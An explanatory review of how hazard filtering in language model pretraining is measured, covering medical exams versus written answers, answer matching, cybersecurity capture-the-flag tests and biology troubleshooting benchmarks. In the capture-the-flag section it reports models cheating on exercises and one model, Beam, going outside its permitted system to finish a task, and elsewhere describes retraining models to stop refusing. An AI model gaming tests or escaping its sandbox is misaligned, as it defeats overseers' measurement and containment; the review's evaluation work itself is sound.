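Some 3,000 general instructions from Alpaca served as a control. If filtering had damaged the models' general ability to write or follow instructions, their answers to these would have become worse too. All the models did about equally well, with a very slight decline after filtering. Rathi and Radford had only one run of each model for this comparison, so the decline could be noise.

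### Close together on exams, far apart in writing

With either token or document filtering, Rathi and Radford's models scored near chance on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token-filtered models scored slightly lower than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU. Under completion scoring, filtered models were again around chance, and token filtering was again slightly more effective. Token filtering also slightly lowered biology scores, but neither filter affected scores in more distant subjects.

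Token filtering cut the number of correct written answers by a factof up to 20 compared with the unfiltered model. Relevance and coherence each fell by a factor of about three. Document filtering also made the answers worse, but by much less. Token filtering also did better on text-prediction loss, the study's third measure.

In the first version of the paper, correct answers fell about tenfold. The change from that figure looks large because a ratio is very sensitive to small differences when one of its numbers is close to zero. If the unfiltered model got 40% of its answers right, a tenfold fall would leave 4% and a twentyfold fall 2%. A few answers marked differently could account for that gap, so the result is better read as "very few correct answers" than as an exact multiple.

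The floor effect could easily have hidden a difference of this kind on the exams. Suppose a document-filtered model knows 4% of the answers to 1,000 questions and a token-filtered model knows 0.4%. In writing, they get about 40 and 4 right, and the difference is more than five times its standard error. On a four-option exam, the know-or-guess formula gives

document filter: 0.04 + 0.96/4 = 28.0%

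token filter: 0.004 + 0.996/4 = 25.3%

The 2.7-point difference is only 1.4 times its standard error if the two scores are independent. Both models would score near chance, even though one has learned ten times as much as the other. Completion scoring wouldn't help, because its chance score is also about 25%.

However, the two tests differed in their questions as well as their format. A licensing exam typically describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, which is much harder than a consumer's question about whether lung cancer can be cured. A model could learn that chemotherapy treats cancer from passing remarks in news stories. A document filter leaves many such remarks in the training data, and they would help with the consumer's question but hardly at all with the exam. In that case, the exams may have correctly shown that neither filtered model knew medicine at exam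 level, while the written test measured easier knowledge that only token filtering had removed. Giving the models the same questions in both formats would show how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from the questions.

Easy knowledge matters less to a developer in some subjects than in others. A few widely reported facts give an attacker little help. But the exams could not have shown that the document-filtered model had kept easy knowledge, and a developer who looked only at the exam results would have thought the filters nearly interchangeable.

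### Wrong, incoherent or unwilling

A model can write a bad answer because it doesn't know the facts or because it can't write a coherent sentence. Rathi and Radford print answers to five randomly chosen questions, and many of them show both problems. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models treated a cold as a matter of temperature. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, one token-filtered model advised keeping the lungs out of the sun.

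The control on general instructions rules out a general inability to write, but not an inability to write about medicine. A token-filtered model has had little or no practice in producing medical words, so its answers to medical questions may be incoherent. The three grades allow a rough check. If only coherent answers can be correct, a twentyfold fall in correct answers and a threefold fall in coherent ones mean that the share of coherent answers that are correct fell almost sevenfold (20/3). Most of the fall in correct answers would then be due to ignorance rather than incoherence. This estimate is only approximate, because 20 is the largest reduction that Rathi and Radford report and it may not come from the same model as the 3.

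The coherence grades may also be too harsh. Most of the ten printed answers from token-filtered models are grammatical English, even when they are absurd. Claude had instructions to ignore logic when judging fluency, so a threefold fall in the grades is surprising. It may have marked some nonsense as bad English anyway, in which case the grades partly reflect the models' ignorance and not just their fluency. Ten answers are too few to be sure.

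Judging correctness in isolation creates the opposite problem. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, can be corrected, the model trained with masking gave general advice on diet and exercise for diabetics. The part of its answer printed in the paper never mentions eyes. Much of the advice is sound, so a grader following the instructions could mark it correct. Such cases can't have been common for the worst token-filtered model, though. Its answers passed only a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model's, so at most 5% of them passed.

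A yes-or-no grade also can't show that an answer is partly right. The document-filtered model's answer included three real treatments and the claim that lung cancer can be cured, but it also listed the types of lung cancer as "lung cancer, lung cancer, and lung cancer". Graders could reasonably disagree about whether to mark this answer correct.

Refusals can also be mistaken for ignorance, because a model that declines to answer gives no correct information. Rathi and Radford ran the written test on models they had not yet trained to refuse medical questions. In a separate experiment they did train models to refuse, and the effect depended on the filter. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model refused harmless general instructions almost as often as medical questions. If they had run the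 written test after this training, some of the difference between the filters would have reflected willingness to answer rather than knowledge. Testers can avoid this by testing before refusal training or by counting refusals separately.

Models with the same pretraining can also give better or worse written answers depending on their conversational training. When Rathi and Radford tried a larger collection of 1.1 million conversations, answers to both medical questions and general instructions became less coherent. Multiple-choice scores depend on extra training too. On practice questions held back from training, the models scored 23% before their multiple-choice training and 66% after it. Rathi and Radford gave each model different extra training for each test, so its exam and written scores come from two different copies.

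### Answer matching

A grader needs less knowledge, and has less room for error, if it can compare a written answer with one known to be right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, turned existing multiple-choice tests into written ones in this way:

1. The tester takes a multiple-choice question and removes the options.
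2. People discard the question if it is too vague without its options or has more than one right answer.
3. The model under test writes an answer in its own words.
4. A grader model reads the question, the written answer and the option that the original test marks as correct, which serves as the reference.
5. The grader decides whether the written answer means the same as the reference.

If the question were what a beekeeper uses to calm a hive, the reference answer would be "smoke", and a model that wrote "a few puffs from a smoker" would pass. The grader only has to check that the two answers mean the same thing, which takes no knowledge of bees.

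Chandak and colleagues wanted to remove the answer options because models can learn to pick the right one without reading the question. O'Brien and colleagues had tested this by showing finished models only the options. Chandak's team went further and trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to spot correct options on part of each test or on its separate training questions. They then tested it on questions it had not seen, again showing only the options.

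| Test | Chance level | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |

Two of these tests were attempts to fix the problem. TruthfulQA v2 cut each question to two options because models could find the answer by looking for the odd one out. GoldenSwag kept the HellaSwag questions that models found hard to guess from the options, but the trained model still did better on it than on HellaSwag, where it scored 87%. Adding options didn't help either. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write the extra wrong options, and these seem to have given the right one away more often.

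The scores measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary exam. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But the result is still relevant to the medical exams, because Rathi and Radford prepared their models largely with practice questions published alongside MMLU. That training could have taught the models some of the same clues, raising filtered models' scores on the medical part of MMLU without teaching them any medicine.

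### Agreement with a trusted grade

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues checked how often each method gave an answer the same mark as a trusted grader. Plain agreement is misleading when most answers are right, because two graders who mark at random will often agree. They therefore used Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

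Chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two graders. If both graders mark 80% of answers correct, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, π is 0.5. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

They began with difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check a written answer exactly. They used each method below to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, could solve a problem when writing its own answer.

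| Method | Agreement with the exact check (π) |
|---|---|
| Completion scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as grader, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as grader, with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as grader, with a reference | 0.98 |

A small grader that had the reference answer did much better than DeepSeek v3 without it, although DeepSeek v3 has almost 400 times as many parameters. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice mismeasured the model's ability, the model picked the right option for a problem that it could not solve in writing.

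O'Brien and colleagues relied on completion scoring to show that their filters brought models close to chance. Its figure of 0.07 on mathematics is a reason to check it against written answers on WMDP, but not to discard it. Mathematics is an unfavourable case because a model usually solves a hard problem by writing out the steps, which completion scoring does not allow. Recalling a fact from a biology paper takes fewer steps. A method can also be wrong about many single questions and still rank two models correctly.

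For questions with answers in words, people had to supply the trusted grades. Chandak and colleagues marked 800 answers from four leading models to questions from each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They used web searches and calculators, and spent more than a minute on a typical answer. Good recent models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models grading without a reference agreed less well with humans, and multiple-choice results agreed even less. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

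This part of the comparison is somewhat biased towards answer matching, because the human graders also worked from the reference answer. If that answer was wrong, a person and a matching model would both repeat the error and count as agreeing. The mathematics results also support answer matching, and they don't have this weakness because a program checked those answers by fixed rules.

The choice of method also changed how models ranked. When Chandak and colleagues switched from multiple choice to answer matching, commercial models built for conversation, such as GPT-4o mini, tended to move up. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B dropped on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond. Developers trained these models differently, so some had probably had more practice at exams and others at conversation. A filtered and an unfiltered model from the same experiment differ only in the text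 removed from training, so their ranking should be less likely to change with the method. A ranking of a filter against another safeguard is more likely to reverse, as it did for the strong filter and circuit breaking.

### Grading the medical answers without a reference

Rathi and Radford's grader judged whether each medical answer was true without a reference answer, a method that Chandak and colleagues found too lenient. Leniency can distort the comparison between filters in either direction.

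If the grader accepts the same share of wrong answers from every model, the real difference between models is larger than the measured one. Suppose the unfiltered model gets 40% of answers right and the filtered model 1%, and the grader also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The measured scores are 43% and about 6%, so a fortyfold difference shrinks to about sevenfold. Like lucky guesses in multiple choice, false acceptances keep the expected free-form score above zero even for a model that gets every answer wrong.

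But a grader is probably more likely to accept a confident, well-written mistake than nonsense. The unfiltered and document-filtered models wrote more fluently about medicine, so they may have had more of their mistakes accepted. That would make token filtering look more effective, compared with document filtering, than it was. Doctors could measure this bias by marking a sample of each model's answers.

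The error from grading without a reference answer may well be small here. Chandak and colleagues tested graders on some of the best models' answers to hard questions, which the grader might have been unable to answer too. Claude Sonnet 4 has far more knowledge of consumer health than a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and should have little trouble spotting an answer that treats a cold as a temperature. A grader without a reference would be less dependable on specialised hazardous biology, where it may lack the knowledge or refuse to discuss the answer.

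Answer matching would not have suited the health questions anyway, because a question such as how a cold differs from Covid has many good answers, none short enough to serve as the single reference. Such questions need a marking guide that lists the points a good answer should contain. Answer matching would work better on the medical exams, and using it there would also show whether the format or the difficulty of the questions made the two filters' results differ.

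WMDP is another natural candidate, because its correct options could serve as references. More biology questions would probably drop out than the 197 that depend on their options, since Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they also required a single right answer. The test would still need a version of each model that can answer in sentences. But it would avoid one danger of free-form testing, because the references are already public and nobody would have to write a new guide to the hazardous answers. A four-billion-parameter grader is nearly as good as a person at matching answers to references, so researchers could run it on their own computers instead of sending their models' answers to an outside company.

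## Cybersecurity: question sets and capture-the-flag exercises

Multiple-choice and written answers both show what a model can state, but breaking into a computer depends much more on what an attacker can do. For example, a quiz might test whether a model can name the buffer overflow, a weakness in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved. The name is in any introductory textbook. To exploit a buffer overflow, an attacker has to find one in thousands of lines of code, work out what would trigger it, write a short program to trigger it, and keep trying after the first dozen attempts fail. Most of this takes ordinary programming and persistence, which a hazard filter doesn't remove.

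A capture-the-flag exercise tests the whole process of an attack, because the model has to break into an isolated test computer to read a hidden string called the flag. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results until the model submits the flag or runs out of attempts. Nobody can guess a flag, so a model without the ability scores about zero, instead of the 25% it would get by guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions.

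### Do the two scores move together?

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 1,753 (87.83%) of 1,996 multiple-choice questions on the techniques that capture-the-flag exercises require. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the model solved only 19.5% of actual exercises when it had no way to look things up. The survey concludes that the main difficulty for models is applying knowledge rather than storing it.

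The two percentages have no common scale, and harder questions or easier exercises would have narrowed the 68-point gap between them. To judge a filter by a question set, a developer needs to know whether a change in the question score comes with a change in the exercise score.

In Amazon's July 2025 assessment, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues tested Nova Premier and its predecessor, Nova Pro, on a collection of public security question sets and 40 public capture-the-flag exercises. Nova Premier did clearly better than Nova Pro on the questions but no better on the exercises.

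A real improvement could easily go undetected with only forty exercises, though. If both models solved about a fifth of them, each score would have a standard error of about six percentage points. Nova Premier would have had to solve about five more exercises than Nova Pro for the difference to be significant by Wang's rule of thumb.

Amazon's safeguards also affected the result. Krishna and colleagues describe six of Nova Premier's attempts. The model captured the flag in one, where it only had to unpack a compressed program and run it. In another, a content filter stopped the model before it had written the attack code. In the other four, it described a sound approach but did not carry it out. They suspect that safety training held it back, but a model that couldn't do the work might have produced the same results. The difference matters for a model that people can download, since they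 can remove its refusals.

In biology, by contrast, Nova Premier scored only two to three points higher than Nova Pro on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, but 14 points higher on multiple-choice questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures and 13 points higher on a written test of the same kind. Correcting a procedure on paper is closer to laboratory work than recalling a fact is. A question set can therefore understate an improvement in practical ability as well as overstate one.

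### Beam and its 50 exercises

In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company excluded operational attack material, such as collections of attack code and malware source code, from the training data. It also trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests.

It is unclear how this exclusion worked. When the developers describe their pretraining filter, they list duplicates, personal data and content that is "not safe for work", and they leave filters for individual harms to future training. The two accounts could both be true if the developers kept attack material out of later training stages only, or avoided certain sources from the start. They do not report how much they removed or check how much remained.

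They then tested Beam on 50 unpublished exercises from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Forty each test a single skill, and ten are long scenarios that require the model to scout a target, find a weakness, exploit it and continue from there. Beam could issue up to 1,000 commands per exercise.

| Difficulty | Exercises | Solved by Beam | Solved by the models in general |
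|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | All or nearly all, for most models |
| Medium | 21 | About half | Half to two thirds |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number | One to six |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | Solved by one model |

These figures put Beam's total in the low to mid twenties. The two best models solved 31 exercises and the weakest solved 6. All were open-weight models, which people can download. Reflection AI's other safety tests compare Beam with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. On the security exercises, Beam did better than every Western open-weight model tested but worse than the best models.

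Irregular also ran its own evaluation. Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at single-skill tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks.

Beam missed five of the easy exercises, which most models solved, but did better than almost all of them on the hard ones. This pattern is hard to explain. Beam may have refused some of the easy exercises, because Reflection AI had trained it to refuse such requests, but the company does not report refusals for this test. Beam may also have lacked some standard techniques because of the excluded material, while its general programming ability helped it solve the harder exercises. With only 14 exercises in each group, chance could also account for much of the pattern.

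Testing an unfiltered version of Beam would help decide between these explanations, but Reflection AI did not do this. Comparing Beam with other companies' models is not a substitute, because those models also differ in size, training and safeguards. The result suggests that a model can solve many routine exercises without training on attack manuals, but only if Reflection AI kept such material out of Beam's training data.

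Reflection AI acknowledges that the score depends on the harness as well as the model. It used its own general-purpose harness without tuning it for security work, and expects that a better one would raise the score. It also notes that real targets have active defenders, while the exercises were isolated and did not test whether an attacker could stay in a system undetected. It therefore treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help in real attacks.

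### What a captured flag can hide

A model can capture a flag without using the skill the exercise is meant to test. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards, so a model may find the answer online or remember it from training. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports an audit of 1,518 attempts, in which 22 models each tried 23 public exercises under three different prompts, and found that every model cheated. Irregular's exercises are unpublished and cut off from the internet, which rules out looking up the answer but not every shortcut. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, Beam could complete one exercise only by going outside the permitted system, and it did so in four of five attempts.

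A failure can be equally misleading. In the same audit of 22 models, Grok 4.20, given the standard prompt, stopped within six messages on 18 of the 23 exercises and never used a tool on 13. The researchers excluded these results because the model had not really attempted the exercises. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that Grok lacked the ability, or that a filter had worked very well.

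All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial progress, as *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* points out. If filtering makes a model fail at the second step of an attack instead of the last, its score is still zero. Recording how far each attempt got would show the difference.

The exercises also have to match the model's ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) omits results on high-school exercises because they had become too easy to be informative. For small models, exercises can be too hard. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, solved 42% of one set of high-school exercises but under 2% of a university set, about three out of 192. Even a filter that removed every relevant fact would lower the university score by less than two points. The floor effect is therefore at least as severe as on multiple-choice tests, even though the lowest possible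 score is zero.

### Adding security text instead of removing it

Several teams have done the reverse of filtering by training an existing model further on security text and comparing it with the original or a similar model. This takes much less computation than training a filtered and an unfiltered model from scratch. But the starting models had already been trained on a great deal of security text, so these experiments show the effect of adding more rather than the effect of having any.

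| Model with added text | Compared with | Change on security question sets | Practical exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Up 13.4 and 2.7 points on two tests, slightly down on four | None reported |
| RedSage 8B, base model | Qwen3-8B-Base | Up 3.75 points on average over nine tests | None reported |
| RedSage 8B, assistant | Qwen3-8B | Up 5.59 points on average over nine tests | None reported |
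| MiST 8B | Qwen3-8B | Up 13.1 points on average over 13 tests | None reported |
| MiST 32B | Qwen3-32B | Up 8.6 points on average over 13 tests | None reported |

Cisco built the first of these models, which Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. The model made its large gain on a test in which it had to identify the standard category of a software flaw from a description.

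Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 11.8 billion tokens of security text. The model's score on the same categorising test rose by 15 points. That test and one other account for four fifths of the average gain over nine tests. The training text included the public catalogues that define such categories, so the gain probably reflects better recall of them. Such recall is useful to a security analyst but is little evidence of whether the model can break into computer systems.

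Suryanto and colleagues also wrote 30,000 multiple-choice questions, a third of them on offensive skills. Training on text that included accounts of how security testers broke into practice systems raised the base model's score on the offensive questions only from 88.2% to 88.7%. The original model may already have learned most of what these questions test, or it may have picked the right options without that knowledge.

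The gains also depend on the test format. One assistant version of RedSage scored 3.9 points higher than Qwen3-8B on the 30,000 multiple-choice questions but about the same on 240 written answers. A second version, trained further on which answers people prefer, gained less on multiple choice (3.0 points) but gave correct written answers about seven percentage points more often. With only 240 questions, that difference is at most about twice its standard error.

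Differences in testing procedure can reverse which of two models scores higher. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that Cisco's model scored about two points lower than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a question set called SecEval. When Suryanto and colleagues gave the same two models SecEval, Cisco's model scored 30 points higher than Llama. Llama's score was 85.5% in the first comparison and 35.4% in the second. Because the models were the same, the difference must come from the version of the test, the prompts or the way the teams extracted and marked the answers.

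In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep the exam format out of the training data. They turned a small collection of expert-checked documents into explanations, dialogues and open questions, and deliberately generated no multiple-choice questions. The large average gains are therefore unlikely to come from practice with the multiple-choice format.

One of their tests, which is closer to practical skill, presents a function with a security flaw and a repaired version of the same function, and a model gets credit only if it classifies both correctly. When the models could reason step by step, the 8B model's score rose from 13% to 15% and the 32B model's fell from 16% to 15%. When they had to answer directly, both models improved to 10%, from 2% and 4%. Random guessing would get both functions right 25% of the time, so the models were apparently classifying many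 flawed functions and their repaired versions the same way. They had learned a lot about security from the extra text but still could not reliably recognise a flaw in code.

None of the three teams reports capture-the-flag results for these models. Ovadia and colleagues say they did not thoroughly test tool use or long tasks, and that their results are evidence of better knowledge and analysis, not of readiness for live security work. The RedSage and Cisco models are public, as are the models they started from, so further testing would take little effort.

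### Practice sessions and practical scores

Another experiment, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did measure practical ability. The researchers collected 6,188 accounts of how people had solved capture-the-flag exercises. They had one language model play the competitor while another, which had the written solution, simulated the computer and gave occasional hints. They kept only sessions that ended with the right flag, trained other models on 9,464 of them, and tested those models on three sets of real exercises from competitions left out of the training data. The largest of their main models, Qwen3-32B, improved on all three.

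| Exercises | Number | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| University | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% |

This shows that specialised material can improve practical performance, but as well as teaching facts about security, the sessions gave the models practice in issuing commands through a harness, reading the output and recovering from mistakes. A seven-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained for software engineering solved none of the exercises before training on the sessions and 46% of the high-school ones afterwards. It almost certainly already had some relevant programming knowledge, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to work in this harness.

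Separating the effect of practice from that of the security content would require a control group trained on equally long sessions of ordinary computer administration. If that group improved almost as much, it would suggest that most of the benefit came from practice rather than from the security content.

### Could filtering lower the quiz score but leave the skill?

There is a good case that filtering could lower a model's quiz scores more than its performance on capture-the-flag exercises. A model trained without pages that name and explain attack techniques should do worse on questions about those names. But it can still learn how programs behave and fail from the ordinary code and documentation that remain in its training data. Filtering can hardly reduce that ability, which WMDP's code-reading questions require and practical exercises rely on even more.

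A model can also make up for missing facts by experimenting. With 1,000 commands, it can try an input, see what happens and find a weakness it has never learned the name of. Developers are deliberately improving this kind of persistence. Beam's later training included large amounts of software engineering and command-line work, which is useful to its customers and probably also to an attacker.

The counter-argument is that hard exercises may require facts that a model can't easily rediscover. A simple model of an exercise shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the chance that the model has the programming skill and persistence to finish, *m* the number of specialised facts it needs, and *q* the chance that it knows each one. If these are independent and the model can't look anything up, then

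chance of success = *s* × *q*^*m*

Suppose *s* is 50% and a filter lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.7. On a four-option quiz about the facts, the model's score would fall from 92.5% to 77.5% if it guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its success rate would stay at 50% on exercises that need none of the facts, but fall from 36% to 17% on exercises that need three. The same 15-point fall in quiz score can therefore come with no loss of practical ability or a loss of more than half, depending on the exercises.

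Zhuo and colleagues' results partly fit this argument. Their training improved Qwen3-32B's score by a quarter on the high-school exercises but almost tripled it on the university ones, where specialised techniques presumably matter more. Ovadia and colleagues also found that their security-trained models gained more than the original Qwen models from later training on the paired functions. Background knowledge may help a model learn a skill even when it does little to improve that skill directly. If so, filtering could also slow someone who tries to retrain the model for attacks.

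As with the open-book biology questions, memorized facts matter less if the model can look them up. Many exercises block internet access to prevent cheating, so they could make a filter look more effective than it would be in a real attack. Running each exercise with and without a library of reference material would show how much of the filter's effect remains when the model can look facts up.

On this evidence, a low multiple-choice score is a weak basis for claiming that a filter has removed a model's practical ability to carry out attacks. Filtering could still be useful in cybersecurity, since it might do little to limit routine attacks but matter for the most difficult ones.

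### The missing filtered and unfiltered pair

No published experiment appears to have used practical security tasks to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models to test a biology filter, and Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content. Most of the other open research on safety filtering that O'Brien and colleagues discuss used models with fewer than two billion parameters. Models that small would probably solve too few exercises to show a difference.

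A suitable pair of models would need to be capable enough to solve a fair share of the exercises without filtering. Both would also need the same training in tool use, since a base model can't work through a harness. That training would have to consist of ordinary software tasks, because Zhuo and colleagues' practice sessions would restore much of what a security filter had removed.

Even then, small effects would be hard to detect. If the unfiltered model solved 42% of the 91 high-school exercises, as Qwen3-8B did, the filtered model would have to score about ten points lower for the difference to be significant by Wang's rule. Using OpenAI's set of more than 100 exercises would not lower that threshold much. Researchers could combine several sets and record partial progress, but they would also have to check for broken exercises, which a model fails with or without filtering. Zhuo and colleagues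 found faults in 6% of the exercises in the three sets they used.

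## gpt-oss and Beam: harder biology tests without an unfiltered comparison

Researchers have trained pairs of models, one with hazardous biology filtered out of its training data and one without the filtering, but have tested them mostly with four-option questions. Companies that release large open-weight models use much harder biology tests, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, interpret a puzzling result or carry out a design task with software. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data of one such model, gpt-oss-120b. It didn't release or describe an unfiltered version, so there is no baseline for working out how much the filtering reduced the abilities these tests measure.

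### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes and ran most of its safety tests on the larger one. It reused GPT-4o's pretraining data filters, which remove harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The company has said little more about the procedure.

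The closest thing to a control is o4-mini, an OpenAI model that does about as well as gpt-oss on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing and then compared their biology scores. They expected o4-mini to do better, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. They conclude that halving the data had no substantial effect.

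That is weak evidence about hazard filters. A model trained on 500 papers on a subject instead of 1,000 may still learn most of the same facts. Wallace and colleagues also don't mention whether o4-mini's data went through the GPT-4o filters. If it did, both models lack the same hazardous text, and comparing them can't measure the effect of removing it.

The two models also differ in general knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and o4-mini 23.4%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. A model that knows fewer facts should fall behind in biology even without a filter. Since gpt-oss did not, scores on the biology tests may depend more on reasoning or web searches than on memory. OpenAI let both models browse the web in at least one of its biology tests.

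### OpenAI's troubleshooting tests

| Test | Answer format | Human reference | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Long written answers | About 20% | 0% as released, above the reference once it stopped refusing |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Short written answers | 54% and 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers | 36.4% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% and 63% | Between the two |
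| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 40% | Above |

For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about common published laboratory procedures and removed the answer options. Each question introduces a serious error into a procedure, describes the bad result and asks for the correction. Nineteen scientists with PhDs provided the human scores, which had a median of 42%. The model card calls the 54% figure a consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile, so it is unclear how good an expert has to be to reach it.

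Outside reviewers asked OpenAI for a similar test whose answers could not have leaked into the training data. For TroubleshootingBench, experts wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not online, then described what happens when someone performs a step badly. OpenAI kept 52 procedures with three questions each. It compared models with 12 experts on one question per procedure and used the experts' 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold.

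A test of unpublished procedures is good for measuring practical help but hard to use for judging a filter. A filter can't remove a procedure that was never in the data, so a low score may have nothing to do with filtering. With only 52 questions, the standard error is also almost seven percentage points near the threshold, so the test would reveal only a large effect.

The models did better against human references on the multiple-choice tests than on the two written troubleshooting tests. The format can't fully explain this difference, because gpt-oss also beat experts on the long-form questions once it stopped refusing. Those questions cover information and planning at each stage of making a weapon. Finding a fault in someone else's procedure seems harder for the models than writing at length about a subject.

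Wallace and colleagues also simulated an attacker who uses millions of dollars' worth of computing to retrain gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. They trained it to comply with harmful requests, search the web and find errors that another model had planted in laboratory procedures. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at correcting procedures. Most of its improvement in biology came from answering instead of refusing and from searching the web. The training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so those questions are not a valid test of the retrained model.

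### A score of zero from a model that knew the answers

The released gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 on the long-form questions because it refused them, so the score is not evidence that the hazard filter worked. After a round of training that rewarded compliance, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and outscored the human experts.

Such cases are common among recent models. In a test of laboratory work on dangerous human pathogens, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If every refusal scores zero, the score a model would get by answering everything lies in this range:

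accuracy ≤ ability ≤ accuracy + refusal rate

The range is narrow for a model that refuses 5% of questions, but a 90% refusal rate makes the score almost useless as a measure of what the model knows. SecureBio therefore also calculates accuracy on only the questions a model answered. This assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it refused, but those are presumably the most sensitive ones, which could be harder or easier than the others.

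A refusal doesn't always mean the model withheld the answer, either. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on tasks with computational biology tools. The model often said it could not help, offered a safer alternative and then gave much of what the original task required. In one planning task, it stated a refusal in every attempt and still earned points.

Testing a version without refusals is a more direct solution. In June 2026, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI intended to release refused a task about getting past the safety screening of DNA orders. A version without refusals set a new record on it, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Rathi and Radford similarly ran their written test before any refusal training.

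### What the Virology Capabilities Test captures

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, to measure practical knowledge that researchers usually learn from colleagues. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A similar question about beekeeping might show a photograph of a comb with patches of empty cells and ask what the keeper should check first.

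SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test that began with more than 500 questions, which virologists contributed from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322. The test covers methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse, but leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

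| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on questions matched to their specialities | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About 54% |

By mid-2026, the best models scored more than twice the experts' average, and GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is a better virologist. SecureBio points out that the answer key records what several experts agreed on, and that a single expert often disagrees with the others. A model that has read the work of hundreds of specialists may be good at predicting their consensus. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, so the key may be wrong on those questions.

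OpenAI reports an average human score of 40% on an earlier set of 350 questions from SecureBio, almost twice the 22.1%. The questions differ, and the scoring may too, since OpenAI describes its version only as multiple choice.

SecureBio thinks the models assembled their practical knowledge from fragments in papers, online forums and patents. If so, a hazard filter would have trouble removing it, because few of the fragments would look dangerous on their own. Giving the test to a filtered and an unfiltered model would be a good way to check this.

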